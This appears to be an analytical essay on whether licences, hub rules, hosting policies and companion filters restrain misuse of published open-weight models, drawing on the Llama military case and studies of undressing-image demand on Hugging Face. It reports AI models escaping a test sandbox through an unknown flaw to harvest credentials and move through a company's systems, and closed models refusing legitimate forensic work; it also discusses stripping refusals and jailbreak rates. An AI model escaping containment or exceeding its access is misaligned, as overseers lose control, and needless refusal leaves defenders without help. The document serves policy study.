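# Rules on published AI model weights: whom licences, hub policies, hosts and companion classifiers can bind

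## What can still be done after model weights are published

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. During training, a developer feeds text to a network and adjusts billions of these weights until the network predicts that text well. The weights determine both what the finished model can do and its tendency to refuse some requests. A fairly short program runs a user's question through them to produce an answer. The developers of the most capable models keep the file on their own machines and sell access over the internet. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, run and change.

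Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers inspect its internals, a ministry use it without sending records to a foreign company, and speakers of a small language adapt it for themselves. But publication is irreversible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, calls open release one-directional because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but nobody can take them back afterwards. When misuse comes to light after release, the developer's only remaining measures are the licence, the rules of the sites that share the model, the policies of companies that run it for others, and filters published beside it. People disagree about whom those measures affect.

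### What a weight holder can do without asking

A current example is Apertus 1.5, which ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in July 2026 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), published that October, gives the size of a saved copy of the larger model as 132 gigabytes, excluding data needed only for training. A firm that tested the model before release found a way to compress it to 49 gigabytes, which fits on a single high-end graphics processor.

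Anyone who has such a copy and runs it on machines they control is a weight holder, and needs no account or internet connection. Liip's *Apertus 1.5*, a guide by a Swiss web agency, recommends running the model locally to people who want nothing to reach a third party. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, the release announcement, the canton of Ticino already uses the earlier version to translate sensitive government documents in-house. This privacy is a large part of why people want open weights, and weight holders with bad intentions have it too.

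A weight holder can also change the model. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples the holder chooses, which can teach the model legal vocabulary or remove its trained refusals. Removing refusals is easy enough that Xu and colleagues did it themselves to every release candidate and gave outside evaluators access to the modified models, so that nobody would judge the release on refusals that might not last.

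Apertus sometimes complies with harmful requests even when its refusals have not been modified. Xu and colleagues tested the 8-billion-weight model on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Direct requests succeeded 1.3% of the time, but human-written jailbreaks (prompts built to get past refusals) succeeded 31.5% of the time. They write that the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is its limited capabilities. Apertus is therefore useful for showing how the measures work, but it is a poor guide to how much damage an open-weight model could do.

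### Why the developer cannot respond

A developer that runs a model on its own servers sees every request, so it can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse, close an account or replace the model overnight. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran itself, then went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found the update excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. It could publish corrected weights, but people with the old file could keep using and sharing it.

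The Apertus developers, too, can patch a published model only by releasing new weights and advising users to download them. They plan to release new weights at least twice a year, partly to honour requests for the deletion of personal data. On the model's download page, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, they "strongly advise" users to download the new version every six months.

This contrast leads to what may be called the static-defender claim, that the defence stays fixed after release while attackers can keep working against it. A jailbreak against a closed model works until the developer notices and blocks it, whereas one against a published model works for as long as anyone keeps the file. Each new technique for stripping refusals also works on old releases.

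Platforms that distribute a model and companies that deploy it can still act after its weights are published. Tse and colleagues write that safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply after release, but also that distribution platforms and downstream deployers hold the main remaining means of control. These statements can both be true, because the first describes someone who runs the model at home and the second describes someone who uses it through another company.

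### The four levers

A post-release lever is a measure against misuse that someone can still apply once the weights are public. The term excludes measures that must come before release, such as filtering dangerous material from the training data, or Z.AI's decision to let vetted security partners evaluate its model GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. Most levers work through an intermediary, which is any hub, host, app maker or payment firm between a model and its user.

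The licence is the only measure that needs no intermediary. It grants permission to use and copy the model, and the developer can attach conditions. The usual condition is an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses that the developer writes and makes binding through the licence or terms of service. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reported that, as of 2023, all ten of the leading developers it covered published their rules and three disclosed how they enforced them.

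Usage policies differ a good deal. OpenAI's policy for gpt-oss-120b essentially requires users to obey applicable law. The policy for the first Apertus release also requires them to cover ETH Zurich and EPFL against third-party claims. A licence relies entirely on the weight holder's cooperation. If the holder ignores it, the model still runs, and the developer can pursue a legal claim of uncertain strength only if it learns of the breach.

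A model hub is a website where people upload, share and download models; Hugging Face is the best known. The hub's staff can refuse an upload or take a page down, and they can offer developers a gate, which is a page visitors must get through before they can download a model. Apertus 1.5 depends on such a gate more than most releases do, because its licence, Apache 2.0, is a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses. Its acceptable use policy is a separate document, which the gate on Hugging Face links to the licence.

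A visitor logs in, clicks "Agree" to confirm that they have read and accepted both texts, and consents to share their email address and username with the developers. This gives the developers a record that the visitor agreed and a way to contact them about updates, but no proof of their identity.

Anyone who declines can't download the files from that page, though copies may exist elsewhere. In *Apertus*, a discussion thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, a commenter argued that someone who accepts the first release's policy and then republishes the unmodified model under Apache 2.0 may still be bound by the policy. People who download that copy, on this reading, need to comply only with Apache 2.0. This is one forum member's view, not a court's, but Apertus 1.5 is set up the same way. Some republishers keep the gate voluntarily. For example, the page for *Apertus 1.5 8B*, a text-only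 conversion, copies the acceptance step and grants access automatically after the click.

Many users never download the weights and instead use a hosted provider, a company that runs the model on its own machines and sells or gives access to it. Featherless' *Apertus v1.5 70B* (2026) is one such offer, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre is setting up a service for its own users and, through them, Swiss academics. A hosted provider has roughly the same control over how customers use the model as a closed developer has, because requests pass through its machines. It can watch for abuse, add filters and close accounts.

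A hosting provider usually sets its rules in its own acceptable use policy. Berget AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) allows the company to end access after a breach and requires customers to make their own users comply. CloudSigma's *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids customers to bypass safety measures built into the models, and those who do risk suspension. These rules depend on the provider's cooperation, because a provider that does not enforce them can serve a modified model to anyone who pays, and the original developer cannot switch it off remotely.

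The last option is a companion classifier, a separate model released with the main one that flags or blocks harmful inputs and outputs if the operator switches it on. It checks requests before they reach the main model, or answers before they reach the user. Casper and colleagues consider such filters very valuable to publish but trivial to disable, since whoever runs the model decides whether to run the filter. Tse and colleagues say the filters still prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated actors and give app makers a starting point for their own safety systems.

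The operator may be a host rather than the end user, and when a host switches the classifier on, its customers cannot switch it off. Apertus 1.5 comes without any output filter. The policy for the first Apertus release had promised users a downloadable file for removing personal data from the model's answers. This would have been a narrower tool than a misuse classifier, but it too would have worked only for operators who applied it.

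| Lever | Who applies it | When it acts | Whose cooperation it needs | If they decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence with acceptable use policy | The developer, at publication | From download through all later use | The weight holder | The model still runs; the developer has at most a legal claim |
| Hub rule, including gated download | The hub; the developer writes the gate's terms | At upload and download | The hub, then the uploader or downloader | If the hub declines, the page stays up; a visitor who declines gets no file there but may find a copy elsewhere |
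| Hosting policy | The hosted provider | At sign-up and with each request | The provider, then the customer | If the provider declines, nobody checks; a customer who breaks the rules can lose the account |
| Companion classifier | The developer publishes it; the operator runs it | Before and after each answer | Whoever operates the model | Nothing filters the exchange |

Someone who runs Apertus 1.5 at home from an ungated copy never clicks "Agree", uses no hosting service and doesn't have to install a filter. A careful host, by contrast, can apply several checks to a single request.

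### Who the attackers are

Who uses the model matters as much as which control is applied. Tse and colleagues sort the people who can use a frontier open-weight model into four tiers by capacity. Ordinary users do not modify weights and rely on published jailbreaks and other off-the-shelf tools. Skilled developers work on a single machine with public fine-tuning and editing tools. Professional teams can fine-tune a model in full and build larger systems around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to those of a model developer. Most people in every tier are harmless, but the tiers suggest four levels of attacker among those who are not.

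The lowest level of misuser is the casual one, who will misuse a tool close at hand but will put little time, money or skill into getting it. Next is the skilled individual, who can fine-tune a model alone and without much money. Above that, an organised criminal group can pay engineers and spread the cost over many victims. The highest level is a state or similarly funded organisation, which could in some cases train its own model.

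The match with the framework's tiers is loose at the bottom, because an ordinary user lacks skill while a casual misuser lacks persistence, and people who lack one do not always lack the other. A professional programmer who tries something harmful and gives up at the first refusal is a casual misuser. A determined adversary, by contrast, will commit whatever resources are needed to get round an obstacle, and may start with no skill and learn. The levels also don't stay separate, because one capable team can publish a modified model that far less skilled people can then download.

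A compliant actor is a person or company that follows a rule because it accepts the rule or has something to lose by breaking it. This includes a firm that follows a hosting policy only because it could lose its account.

A measure's effect depends on what people do once it blocks them. Suppose a host closes a hundred accounts for forbidden use (the figures are invented), and eighty of the owners carry on with another host or a downloaded copy. This move by blocked misusers to another tool, site or method is called displacement. The twenty people the measure stopped are marginal attackers, meaning attackers whose choice or success changes because of the measure. The marginal attackers of a release are the people it enables to do something they otherwise would not have done.

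A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what people could already do by other means. Tse and colleagues argue that a model adds very little if it only repeats what is cheap and available elsewhere, and they complain that most evaluations still do not measure models against such a baseline. Estimates of what measures taken after release prevent also need a baseline, because a closed account or a refused download shows only that someone met an obstacle.

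### Three views

Some argue that measures available after publication, such as licences and hub policies, affect only people who would behave anyway, because everyone else can refuse to cooperate. Others argue that these measures stop most misuse, because most misusers are not determined and small obstacles put them off. A third group sees them as meant for legitimate companies, which need to know what they may do with a model and have something to lose if they break the rules.

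## The view that these rules reach only people who would obey them

People make this argument about ordinary software too. In the GNU Project essay *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, the programmer Richard Stallman opposes licence conditions on what people do with a program. He argues that a condition against fraud would be superfluous in a country where fraud is a crime, and that a condition against torture would fail because a developer can enforce a licence only through the state: "A state that wants to carry out torture will ignore the license." On this reasoning, a use condition either repeats a law that already applies or depends on the cooperation of the people it targets.

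Transformer's November 2024 article *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* makes this argument bluntly about Meta's open-weight Llama models. Meta published them with trained refusals, an acceptable use policy and an optional safety filter that users had to download and install themselves. The writer called Meta's guardrails and policies "theatre, designed to provide political cover rather than meaningful protection". Removing Llama 2's safety training cost $200, according to a study the writer cites, and anyone who found that too technical could download a copy from Hugging Face with the training already removed.

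The writer also asked Meta how and how often it enforced its terms, got no answer, and found no public case of enforcement. Researchers at Indiana University had found hacking tools on the dark web that ran on jailbroken copies of Llama 2. The security firm CrowdStrike suspected that someone had used Llama 2 to hack a North American financial company. The writer granted that people also jailbreak closed models, though the developers of those models can respond.

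Other authors apply this argument to particular measures. Casper and colleagues call companion filters trivial to disable. They add that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper-resistant training can at best make doing so onerous. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, argues that a person running the model independently can bypass access controls, usage monitoring and watermarks (hidden marks that identify a model's output). Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, apply the argument to licences and conclude that access to the weights is a more pressing concern than legal restrictions on their use. The argument does not extend to hosting policies, because a hosted provider's customer never holds the weights.

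### The argument step by step

The reasoning that these authors share goes roughly like this:

1. A post-release lever can stop someone only if that person needs an intermediary that applies it, or would lose something by breaking it.
2. A determined adversary who has a copy of the weights needs no intermediary and has nothing to lose.
3. So the lever does not stop determined adversaries.
4. People who comply with the lever bear its costs.
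5. So the lever burdens innocent people and leaves dangerous ones alone.

The claim that a rule can bind someone only through an intermediary or a possible loss is nearly true by definition. If no company stands between a person and the model, and nobody can punish that person, only their own willingness makes them follow the rule. But the claim leaves out effort. Someone who could get round a filter may not bother, and the view that small obstacles stop most misuse starts from this point. It also matters whether the intermediary wants to apply the rule. People who buy hacking tools on the dark web depend on a seller, but the seller has no reason to enforce Meta's policy.

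Determined adversaries differ in how much they depend on others and how much they risk by breaking the rules. An army's research institute has its own computers and no account for Meta to close. A criminal group may run a model on its own machines but still depend on a payment company, and some state groups use hosted services.

How many misusers fit the description is also an empirical question, and Transformer's examples don't settle it. They show that some people got round Meta's measures, but reports of misuse don't include people who met the same measures and gave up.

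The burden on people who comply is also a factual matter, and it differs between types of control. A licence clause may place no burden on most users, while an over-cautious filter can stop lawful work altogether.

Even if every step of the argument were correct, it would not show that the rules reach only people who would obey them. That conclusion also assumes that everyone else is a determined misuser, but casual misusers are neither obedient nor determined.

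### Meta's licence and the Chinese military

Transformer's writer and Özcan and colleagues rely on the same case. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Reuters report by Pomfret and Pang (2024) published on 1 November, describes a paper by six researchers from three Chinese institutions. Two of the institutions come under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama with 13 billion weights on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They called the result ChatBIT and built it to gather and process intelligence and to answer military questions. They wrote that they would later explore using it for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

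Cheung (2024) examined the Chinese papers in more detail in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute. In the researchers' own tests, ChatBIT scored higher than Vicuna-13B, another model derived from Llama, on standard measures of translation and summarising. ChatBIT also described the US Army Research Laboratory accurately when asked about it, while Vicuna gave a wrong description.

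Cheung also found other military work using Llama. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state defence conglomerate, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar in simulated air combat. Their system's simulation score rose by about 25 to 31%. A research institute under the arms maker NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to control simulated forces in training exercises.

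It is less clear how useful this was to the Chinese military. Pomfret and Pang could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens (word fragments) used to train most such models. She had an interest in playing the story down, but the number of records comes from the Chinese researchers.

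The breach of the licence is clearer. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* bars use for military purposes, warfare and espionage. The researchers may have started from the original Llama instead. Pomfret and Pang named Llama 2 but dated its release to February 2023, when, by Cheung's account, Meta's researchers published their paper on the original model. Which model they used makes little difference, because Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* for the original also ruled out "military purposes".

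In response, Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Her statement described the terms correctly but had no effect on the copy the researchers already had.

Meta did have some powers on paper. Under the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, anyone who uses any part of the model agrees to the terms, whether or not they clicked "I Accept". Meta may end the agreement after a breach, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. California courts have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes. Meta also gave an email address for reports of forbidden use, and asked people who downloaded the model from Hugging Face for their contact details.

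But Meta could not see the model running, switch it off or check that anyone had deleted it. Courts may be able to enforce such terms against a company within their reach. Against a Chinese military institute, Meta would have faced the GNU Project's problem, because it would have needed help from the state whose army was using the model. The researchers named Llama in a published paper, so they do not seem to have worried about the licence.

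Cheung calls the licence restrictions "paper tigers", and the evidence supports him for this group, but their failure may not have done much damage. The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024), a commentary from a US think tank, described the 13-billion-weight model as not particularly powerful. DeepSeek-V2.5, a Chinese model, already rivalled the much larger Llama 3 70B on most available benchmarks. If so, Llama added little risk, because the PLA could have started from a Chinese model instead. The think tank worried more about Meta publishing far more capable models on the same terms.

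The same clause also applied to the American military. The Llama 2 policy bars use for warfare and for materials and activities under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US arms-export rules, so it covered much of the work of US defence contractors. On 4 November, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that US national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, could use Llama. Fortune (2024) thought the announcement was probably not a reaction to the Reuters story, because that many partnerships would take more than a couple of days to arrange. Meta later extended the offer to other governments in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025).

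The Foundation for American Innovation said the US military was getting permission at least five months after the PLA had "deployed" a Llama-derived model. That overstates what Reuters had established, since nobody had confirmed any deployment. It is also unclear how long the clause held American firms back. Clegg described Lockheed Martin as having already built Llama into its AI systems, so some contractors may have had private permission earlier. Still, American contractors needed an exemption from a rule that the Chinese researchers ignored, as this view predicts.

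The case prompted calls for legislation in Washington. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, said it showed the need for export controls on AI models, according to Fortune. Such controls would bind the American developer before release, while it could still withhold the weights.

### Whether an argument about bans applies to licences

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, made a similar argument in July 2026 about a different measure. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and that the Trump administration was weighing action against open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the administration not to restrict them. Anthropic,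 which sells access to closed models, did not sign, and critics accused it of using safety to protect its business.

In reply, Amodei wrote that he had never supported a ban on open-weight models. He worried that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he thought open-weight models might carry a higher risk than closed ones. But he argued that forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would do nothing about this, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, so his argument went against his company's commercial interest, although he was also defending himself against an accusation.

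Amodei's argument applies only in part to licences and hub rules, which he was not writing about. It applies best to the forbidden uses in a licence, because someone planning a cyberattack will not stop on reading that the licence disallows it. But a ban on business use fails because it is addressed to the wrong people, whereas a licence is addressed to everyone who has the model, including the attacker, and fails because it cannot make the attacker comply. A ban would also take the whole model away from companies with lawful uses for it, while an acceptable use policy takes away only the uses on its list.

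The argument applies much less well to hub rules. A hub can delete a modified model without the misuser's cooperation. The hub itself has to cooperate, but it is usually a legitimate business. The same is true of a hosted provider that closes an account. Bad actors may rarely be legitimate businesses, as Amodei says, but they can be customers of legitimate businesses, so a rule that binds the business can reach them. They may still be able to find the same model or service elsewhere.

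Amodei proposes mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He accepts that the testing would have to be global to be effective, and so would need China's agreement. This approach avoids relying on users to obey rules after release, but every developer of a capable model would have to comply, including those outside American jurisdiction.

### What the rules cost people who follow them

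A rule against misuse hardly burdens law-abiding people unless its wording covers some of their lawful work or its enforcers cannot tell them from misusers. Meta's military clause is worded this broadly. So is the Llama 2 policy's ban on creating malicious code, which, read literally, would stop a security team from writing a sample virus to test its own defences.

A case from July 2026 shows what happens when a filter cannot identify its users. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent got into part of the company's internal systems through a malicious dataset. Over a weekend, it collected login credentials and moved between internal clusters of machines. It left a log of more than 17,000 events, and staff wanted language models to help them work out what it had done.

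The staff first tried leading closed models through the vendors' commercial services. The analysis required submitting large volumes of real attack commands and code, and the vendors' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on their own machines. With AI agents reading the log, they did in hours what would usually take days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

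Hugging Face did not yet know which model the attacker had used. It suggested a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one, and wrote that either way the attacker "was bound by no usage policy", while guardrails blocked Hugging Face's own investigation. It added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. The incident seems to show that rules bind only people who would obey them, though facts that came out later complicate that reading.

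On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were its own models. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that the models had been trying to solve a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, escaped their isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, and searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, added that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that the main one was an internal research model. Forlini also reported, from Hugging Face's later technical account, that Anthropic's Opus and Fable were the closed models that refused much of the forensic work.

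OpenAI was running its own models in its own test, so the attacker was not a weight holder who had ignored a licence, and no open-weight licence, hub gate or companion classifier had failed to restrain the models. The refusals came from closed models whose vendor applies its safeguards to each request, not from a post-release control, and they would have happened even if nobody had ever published a model's weights.

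The episode does give some evidence that filtering requests by content alone will block some defenders along with attackers. This matters for open-weight models when a hosting provider turns on a companion classifier. An investigator who sent the same log to GLM-5.2 through a host with a strict filter might well have been refused too. Hugging Face's staff avoided this by running the model themselves and choosing which filters applied, which a determined adversary can also do.

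It is hard to say how much the refusals hurt Hugging Face, because it did not report how much time it lost before changing models. The company also has a stake in the question, since, as The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure* noted, it is one of the largest platforms for open models and benefits if people think security work depends on them. The same refusals might have hurt a smaller company more. One commenter on the disclosure asked whether firms with little computing hardware could do such an analysis at all, and another replied that four desktop AI computers would be enough to run GLM-5.2.

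### A rule that misses the worst offenders

People who favour these rules can accept most of this and still want to keep them. A rule that fails to stop the worst offenders is still worth keeping if it stops other people and prevents enough harm to justify the burden it imposes.

Suppose, with invented figures, a model attracts 1,000 casual misusers who would each do one unit of harm and five determined adversaries who would each do 1,000 units. A hub rule that deters half of the casual misusers prevents 500 of the 6,000 units of harm, or about 8%. If the five adversaries could each do only 50 units, the same rule would prevent 500 of 1,250 units, or 40%.

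The rule prevents 500 units of harm in both cases, though it looks much better in the second, and those 500 units are what to compare with its drawbacks. The harm it misses matters for a different decision, whether to publish the weights at all. If five people could each do enormous damage with a model, a rule that stops 500 others is a poor reason to release it.

Most writers who hold this view are mainly concerned with the decision to release a model. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. Transformer's writer accepted that the benefits of publishing weights might outweigh the harms, but objected to Meta presenting its policy as a form of control. Casper and colleagues leave acceptable use policies outside the scope of their paper, but say that such measures may still be crucial. De Gregorio considers many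 standard mitigations ineffective after release, but still suggests exploring ways to build extra steps into a published model to slow malicious users.

A condition against fraud adds something wherever an intermediary can act on it, though the GNU Project considers it superfluous where fraud is already a crime. Prosecution takes time and needs evidence that a crime has happened, while a host whose terms forbid fraud can close an account the same day. The condition adds little against someone running the model at home.

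A weak rule can do harm if it makes people think a risk is under control. A Transformer article cites Meta's own research, which found that Llama 3 complied with clearly malicious prompts up to 26% of the time. Meta's researchers wrote that they expected developers to add guardrails in all deployments. A careful company probably would, but an attacker would not, so a model developer who relied on that expectation would underestimate the risk of release. A policy could cause more harm than it prevents if having one persuades a developer to publish a dangerous model it would otherwise have withheld. The article does not show that this happened with Llama.

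## The view that small obstacles stop most misuse

People who believe small obstacles stop most misuse think that most misusers are casual. In their view, casual misusers use the nearest tool that works, usually a website, phone app or chat bot. Someone else runs that tool and can refuse the request.

This kind of refusal works even if the misuser is unwilling to follow rules. A pupil who uploads a classmate's photograph to a website and asks for a nude version has probably never read the licence of the model behind the site and may not care what it says. But the rule binds the site's operator, which has something to lose by breaking it. If the operator blocks the request, the pupil gets no image.

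The tool's operator may be no more willing than the pupil to accept the rule. But it depends on other companies, such as the hub that supplies its model, the firm that rents it computers, the app store that lists it and the card network that collects its fees. Any of them can cut it off, and so bind a misuser even when neither the misuser nor the operator accepts the rule. A licence adds little by itself, though it can give these companies a reason to act.

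An obstacle imposed by an intermediary stops a share *h* × *r* × (1 − *d*) of would-be misusers, where *h* is the share who go through an intermediary, *r* is the share of those whom the intermediary turns away, and *d* is the share of those turned away who then get what they wanted somewhere else. If nine in ten go through an intermediary, which turns away two thirds of them, and half of those find another way, the obstacle stops 30%. If everyone turned away finds another way, it stops nobody. Supporters of this view think that *h* is high, that *r* could be high if companies made an effort, and that *d* is well below one.

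The best measurements concern sexual images of real people made without their consent. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the anonymous forum 4chan, notes that older face-swapping software required substantial expertise, whereas today's paid websites need only a photograph and a click. School pupils now make these images too. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) cites a count of publicly reported cases in 90 schools since 2023, involving more than 600 students.

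They also describe how, around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X found that the chatbot Grok, which was built into the site, would undress women in pictures posted there. By one estimate, users made 6,700 such images an hour at the peak, before the company put the feature behind a paywall. Grok's operator could restrict it for everyone because users never had the weights.

### What visitors ask of a free demo

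Besides storing models, Hugging Face hosts Spaces, free demos that run a model for anyone who opens the page. Visitors install nothing and never hold the weights, so Hugging Face is a hosted provider here as well as a hub. Its content policy forbids sexual content created without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) checked whether anything in the demos enforced this policy.

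On 25 June 2026 they collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories of generative task, up to 100 in each. They then had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the source code of those that produce images or video. The Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, whose senior Democrat later took up the findings, puts the number of these Spaces at nearly 500. Only 3% of them checked the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture.

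The few exceptions mostly used a safety checker that comes with the image model Stable Diffusion and withholds pictures that look sexually explicit. This checker is a companion classifier that the demo's author has left on. GLM-5.2 may have misread some of the code, and reading the code would miss a filter that runs elsewhere, such as in a remote service that the Space calls. But even if the true figure were several times 3%, most demos would still have no filter.

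A demo without a filter might still be harmless if the model behind it refused, so Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the models behind the top nine image-editing Spaces in Hugging Face's default ranking. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain six-word request to undress that person. Seven of the nine complied. Stan (2026) points out in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Gemini and ChatGPT refuse this kind of request. Nine models and one request cannot give a rate for the whole site, but they show that visitors needed no skill to misuse most of its most prominent image editors in this way.

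To measure demand, the researchers put up image-editing Spaces and logged what visitors asked for. Every visitor got a generic error message instead of a picture. Nothing about the Spaces suggested sexual use, and a notice told visitors not to submit personal information or pictures they had no rights to. In a week the researchers collected 1,081 unique submissions in 33 languages. They used Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 to sort the submissions and checked some of its decisions by hand.

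Sexual requests made up 73% of the total, and the rest were ordinary jobs such as removing a background. Of the sexual requests, 83% were for undressing or otherwise sexualising a person in the uploaded picture, about 60% of all requests. Women were the targets in 95% of those cases. Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable person. Most of the others seemed to show ordinary people, though Bouchaud and Semenzin could not tell how many were real and how many AI-generated.

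The researchers call 73% a lower bound for such Spaces, because theirs did not advertise sexual uses. It could still overstate the share of visitors who made sexual requests. To protect privacy, the researchers logged no accounts or addresses, so nobody knows how many people sent the 1,081 submissions. Someone who got the error message may have reworded the request and tried again, and each new wording would have counted separately. People with ordinary photographs to edit can also use Gemini or ChatGPT, which would leave a higher proportion of sexual requests for sites that do not refuse them. If that explains part of the 73%, some of these visitors had already been refused elsewhere and kept looking, which counts against the idea that small obstacles make people give up.

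AI Forensics has published two figures for requests for sexual images of children. Bouchaud and Semenzin put them at 6.7% of sexual requests. A follow-up note, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), puts them at "up to 4.5%" of all queries (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate imagery). Most of the gap comes from the different bases. Since 73% of submissions were sexual, the first figure is about 4.9% of the total, or roughly 53 submissions, against about 49 on the note's figure. The researchers do not explain the remaining difference, but reclassifying about four requests would account for it. On either figure, their demos received around 50 such requests in a week.

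### Whether Hugging Face could refuse

Hugging Face saw the findings before publication, and AI Forensics incorporated some of its comments into the report. Senator Margaret Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to the company's chief executive on 30 July, citing the company's reported statements to the press. According to those reports, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, but said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform would not be technically possible. Others argued that nobody could moderate Spaces, because each one runs whatever code its author has written.

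Bouchaud and Faddoul replied that 83% of the 55 most "trending" image-editing Spaces use Gradio, a toolkit whose apps other programs can operate automatically, so Hugging Face could test most of these Spaces without reading their code. The two researchers built an automatic tester that checks whether a Space returns a sexual image that still shows the face from the uploaded picture. It checks for the face because people also make sexual images of invented characters. By August the tester had found several Spaces that could undress an arbitrary person.

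They concede that it depends on an arbitrary threshold for how alike two faces must be, that users also ask for degrading images without nudity, and that it misses requests for celebrities made without a photograph. Hugging Face's objection and their reply can both be right. Checking every request on the site's 1.5 million Spaces may well be impractical. Regularly testing the popular image editors and closing those that fail looks much easier, and would stop most visitors from finding the failing ones by accident.

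Officials have begun to press Hugging Face. Hassan asked the company to say by 20 August how many Spaces it had identified and removed. According to Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the French police service that takes reports of illegal online content. From 2 December 2026 an EU ban will cover AI systems designed to make such images and, as Bouchaud and Semenzin describe it, systems without reasonable safeguards against making them. Officials can send such demands to Hugging Face's chief executive and offices, but finding someone who runs the same model at home is much harder.

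### Paid apps for the curious, home tools for the committed

It is harder to establish how many people use a company's tool and how many run their own. In *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) compared discussions of making these images on Reddit and 4chan. They collected 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities devoted to AI sexual content and 282,154 from a long-running series of 4chan threads, all posted between June and November 2025. They analysed only the text, not the images.

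On Reddit they concentrated on paid apps that undress people in photographs. They found 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned one, and two thirds of these carried a referral link, which earns the poster app credits when a newcomer signs up. Most promoters posted only a few times. One discussion that opened with a referral link in July was still attracting replies in November, many with their own links. The word "consent" appeared in one of the 3,683 posts and comments. A curious person who asks in one of these communities how to make such an image will probably become a company's customer.

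Regulars on 4chan dislike paid apps and prefer to make images on their own machines. Three quarters of the requests for resources there were for tools for doing this. People who give advice, whom Medeiros and colleagues call "educators", wrote only 1.3% of the posts, but their posts drew more replies on average than most others. Of 172 users who posted images under a name, 71 had started in another role, and 40 of those 71 had exchanged posts with an educator before they began posting images.

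This evidence for the effect of teaching is weaker than it may look. Named users wrote only about 4% of the posts, and the 40 need to be compared with people who talked to educators but never went on to make anything. Still, it shows how someone can start out needing help and end up needing no company's service, like the misusers described in the first view.

4chan was not much use to people who didn't want to learn to make images themselves. Posters made 17,702 requests for someone else to make an image, and only 62 got a reply with an image or a tool. Some requesters may have received one in private, since the regulars also run closed groups on messaging apps. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that disappointed requesters may turn to the educators or to paid apps, but cannot say how many gave up. This view would predict that a good share did.

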